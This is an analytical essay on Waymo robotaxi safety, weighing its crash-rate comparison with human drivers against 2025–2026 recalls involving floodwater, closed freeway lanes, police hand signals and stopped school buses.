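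The human average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo defends the comparison on the grounds that these are the drivers actually on the road, and it wants to know how its cars change the existing level of danger. That is useful to a city, but a sober, careful person deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a stricter comparison. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the study doesn't separate out sober, attentive drivers.

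The uncertainty in comparing driverless and human crash rates comes mainly from the smaller of the two records. A few hundred million driverless miles can therefore be informative even though Americans drive trillions a year. In Waymo's example, which uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, extending the human record beyond 100 million miles hardly changes the margin of error.

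Some comparisons that make robotaxis look worse than human drivers mistakenly use the number of crashes in police data instead of the number of vehicles that crashed. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should be compared with the second figure.

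Other limits are harder to remove. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of the five areas in the comparison gets much snow, and analysts also note that the cars drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as one between two drivers who swerved to avoid it. Police data also omit human drivers whose vehicles weren't touched, which keeps the comparison fair, but it means we can't tell from these figures whether robotaxis cause such crashes more often than people do.

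Waymo combines the miles from every version of its software, so the total is weaker evidence about the version now in use. It doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a reliable one. The published figures imply that its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had 58.

These objections could lower the 82% figure but are unlikely to eliminate a difference this large. For Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers on injury crashes, the true human rate would have to be less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate. The figures are therefore good evidence that the service injures fewer people on the city streets where it runs. They measure the whole service, including remote assistance and the company's decisions about where and when to drive, so they don't show how good the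 cars' perception is on its own.

### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the event in its defect notice to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles whose software might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

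This looks like a failure to respond, because the car had detected the hazard. Perception may also have fallen short, since a shallow puddle and a flood can both look like a flat, shiny surface. The software may have found the water but been unable to estimate its depth, which the planner needed to decide whether to drive through.

Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank. The form doesn't give the depth the software estimated, if it estimated one. It also doesn't explain why the planner chose to continue or why the problem affects only faster roads. One possibility is that the software gave too much weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic.

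As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions to keep its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. This is a sensible temporary measure, but it protects only against floods that the company anticipates, because it does not make the cars stop at floodwater. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy. The Waymo cars that got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco that November may have had a different problem, since the recall concerned faster roads.

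### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo changed its software or operations several times in 2026 to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones, but after each change more cars drove into them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
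| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | All driverless cars receive new software; freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo makes a further software change |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter coned-off lanes |
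| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall |

The first 13 entries appear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which also refers to an unspecified number of "other events". In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. The closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could have guarded against this failure of perception by marking them on the cars' maps.

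According to the filing, the software in the Bay Area cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. For example, one car might have recognised the cones but driven between them to avoid a merging lorry, while another might have treated the cones as scattered objects with a usable lane behind them. The filing doesn't specify which explanation applies to which of the seven cars, and the space for the cause is blank here too. A passenger in one of them told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge, which fits either explanation.

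The two faults need different repairs, because a better classifier won't help if the planner gives a closure lower priority than a lorry. The June software therefore improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made a car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in one, and Waymo let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered a closure. Slowing down is especially useful because it reduces the danger to workers even after the other measures have failed, but the car must still detect that it might be in a construction zone.

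Recall 26E086, of 19 November, covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the eight incidents up to 6 November and the three that followed. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the 6 November change was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that the three cars entered coned-off lanes only days later. It also quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again combines the two kinds of failure.

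It is hard to judge from these numbers whether the June software helped. The later entries might involve kinds of closures that the update didn't cover, and the fleet was growing. To find out, outsiders would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after the update. Waymo's crash comparison doesn't help, because it excludes freeways.

California's DMV banned Waymo from freeways because the problem had recurred. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. Three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Rivers reports that the car on Highway 280 briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The DMV's main concern was the workers and equipment inside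 construction zones.

Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had occurred near the Highway 101 site. It also stopped driverless freeway trips outside California. It had opened freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including those in California, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Before the cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. As of the end of November, the only remedy for the closed-lane recall was to keep the cars off freeways.

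Waymo filed another recall the same day because its cars did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had already corrected the fault with a software update. Hand signals pose a similar kind of difficult perception problem, since a car has to recognise an officer and understand that her gesture overrides the traffic light.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus but then set off again too early.

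NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a much fuller explanation than the other two filings. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle.

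This was mainly a failure to respond properly. Besides detecting the bus, the car had to predict correctly that the bus would stay where it was. The rule about blocking priority vehicles had caused no known trouble of this kind before the predictions changed, so testing the rule or the predictions alone could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo again left the cause field blank, although the cause is largely clear from the description above. The report gives no reason why testing before release missed the behaviour. It also omits how many stopped buses the cars had encountered, so nobody can use it to calculate how often they made the mistake.

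The first case Waymo knows of in which one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus occurred on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of a case in Georgia. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that because Waymo's fleet covered about two million miles a week, it had probably done the same thing before. Waymo decided on an urgent software change on 30 October and had installed it in every affected car by 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

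A Waymo passed a stopped bus "while the student was still in the road", according to a letter from Austin's school district quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the pause. It argued that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, although Austin's schools reported five more incidents after the updates (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

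In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo says it has received no citation for passing a school bus since March 2026.

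The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though NHTSA says most of those it counted came afterward. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix could be several times as long. Suppose there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next eight. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from 20 to 7.5. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is not public, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. Still, if the fix had fully solved the problem, few incidents would have followed it.

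The later incidents may also have other causes. In the January 2026 case in Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were not active. The Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and three human drivers passed the bus before the car requested help. The car's mistake had no obvious connection to getting out of the bus's way, so the November update could have worked as intended and still not prevented it.

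### Smaller fleets and another planet

No other driverless operator has published a crash comparison on this scale. In October 2026 NHTSA began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists four reports, three of them from social media, with no crashes or injuries. The agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation. Four reports would be weak evidence of how often the cars speed, even if all were accurate, because nobody knows how many school zones the cars passed at a legal speed.

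Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles without a driver when one of them dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. At the human crash rates Waymo uses, human drivers would have had one or two crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance. Cruise had therefore driven too few miles to show whether its cars had fewer such crashes than human drivers.

Software does more than 90% of the Perseverance rover's driving on Mars, but that figure doesn't measure how often it makes a mistake. The rover can stop and wait for instructions without blocking traffic or endangering anybody. Its record is good evidence that a machine can navigate rough ground by itself, but it can't show how well such software would detect a child behind a parked car.

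### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

Crash rates don't capture most of the dangerous behaviour behind these recalls, because it caused no harm. The 24 closed-lane entries and 25 school bus violations listed above added no known injury crashes to Waymo's total. Even if one of them had injured somebody, the overall reduction would have fallen by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

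The crash rate also averages over all the miles the cars drive, and only a tiny share of those are near a stopped school bus. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car encounters a stopped bus every 10,000 miles, and that human drivers injure a child in one such encounter in a million. If Waymo's cars were 50 times as dangerous in that situation, they would injure one child in 20,000 encounters, or one every 200 million miles. Their overall rate of injury crashes would rise by less than 1% and would still be about 82% lower than that of human drivers.

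Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet run the same software, so they may all misread the same closure in the same way. This is probably why five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on another. If workers had been standing in their path, one night could have added several serious crashes to a total of about three. Waymo's margins of error don't account for this, because the method used to calculate them treats crashes as independent events.

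Shared software also lets a company correct a fault across its fleet quickly. Waymo updated every affected car within 12 days of finding the school bus fault, and no campaign could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But the company then needs evidence that the update works around stopped school buses, such as results from a few thousand staged or recorded encounters.

Whether people are justified in relying on the cars therefore depends on what they need the cars to do. For a passenger crossing San Francisco on ordinary streets, there is strong evidence that the trip is less likely to end in an injury crash than if an average human were driving. A road worker behind a line of cones needs the car to stay out of the closed lane, and Waymo has not yet shown that its cars will. For a child getting off a school bus, the evidence is mixed. The drop in citations is encouraging,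 but nobody outside the company and its regulators knows how many school buses the cars have encountered.

The need for those figures will grow with the fleet. According to reports in October 2026, Waymo planned to expand to 20,000 cars. If the new cars drove as much as the present ones and the failure rates stayed the same, each of these mistakes would happen more than four times as often.
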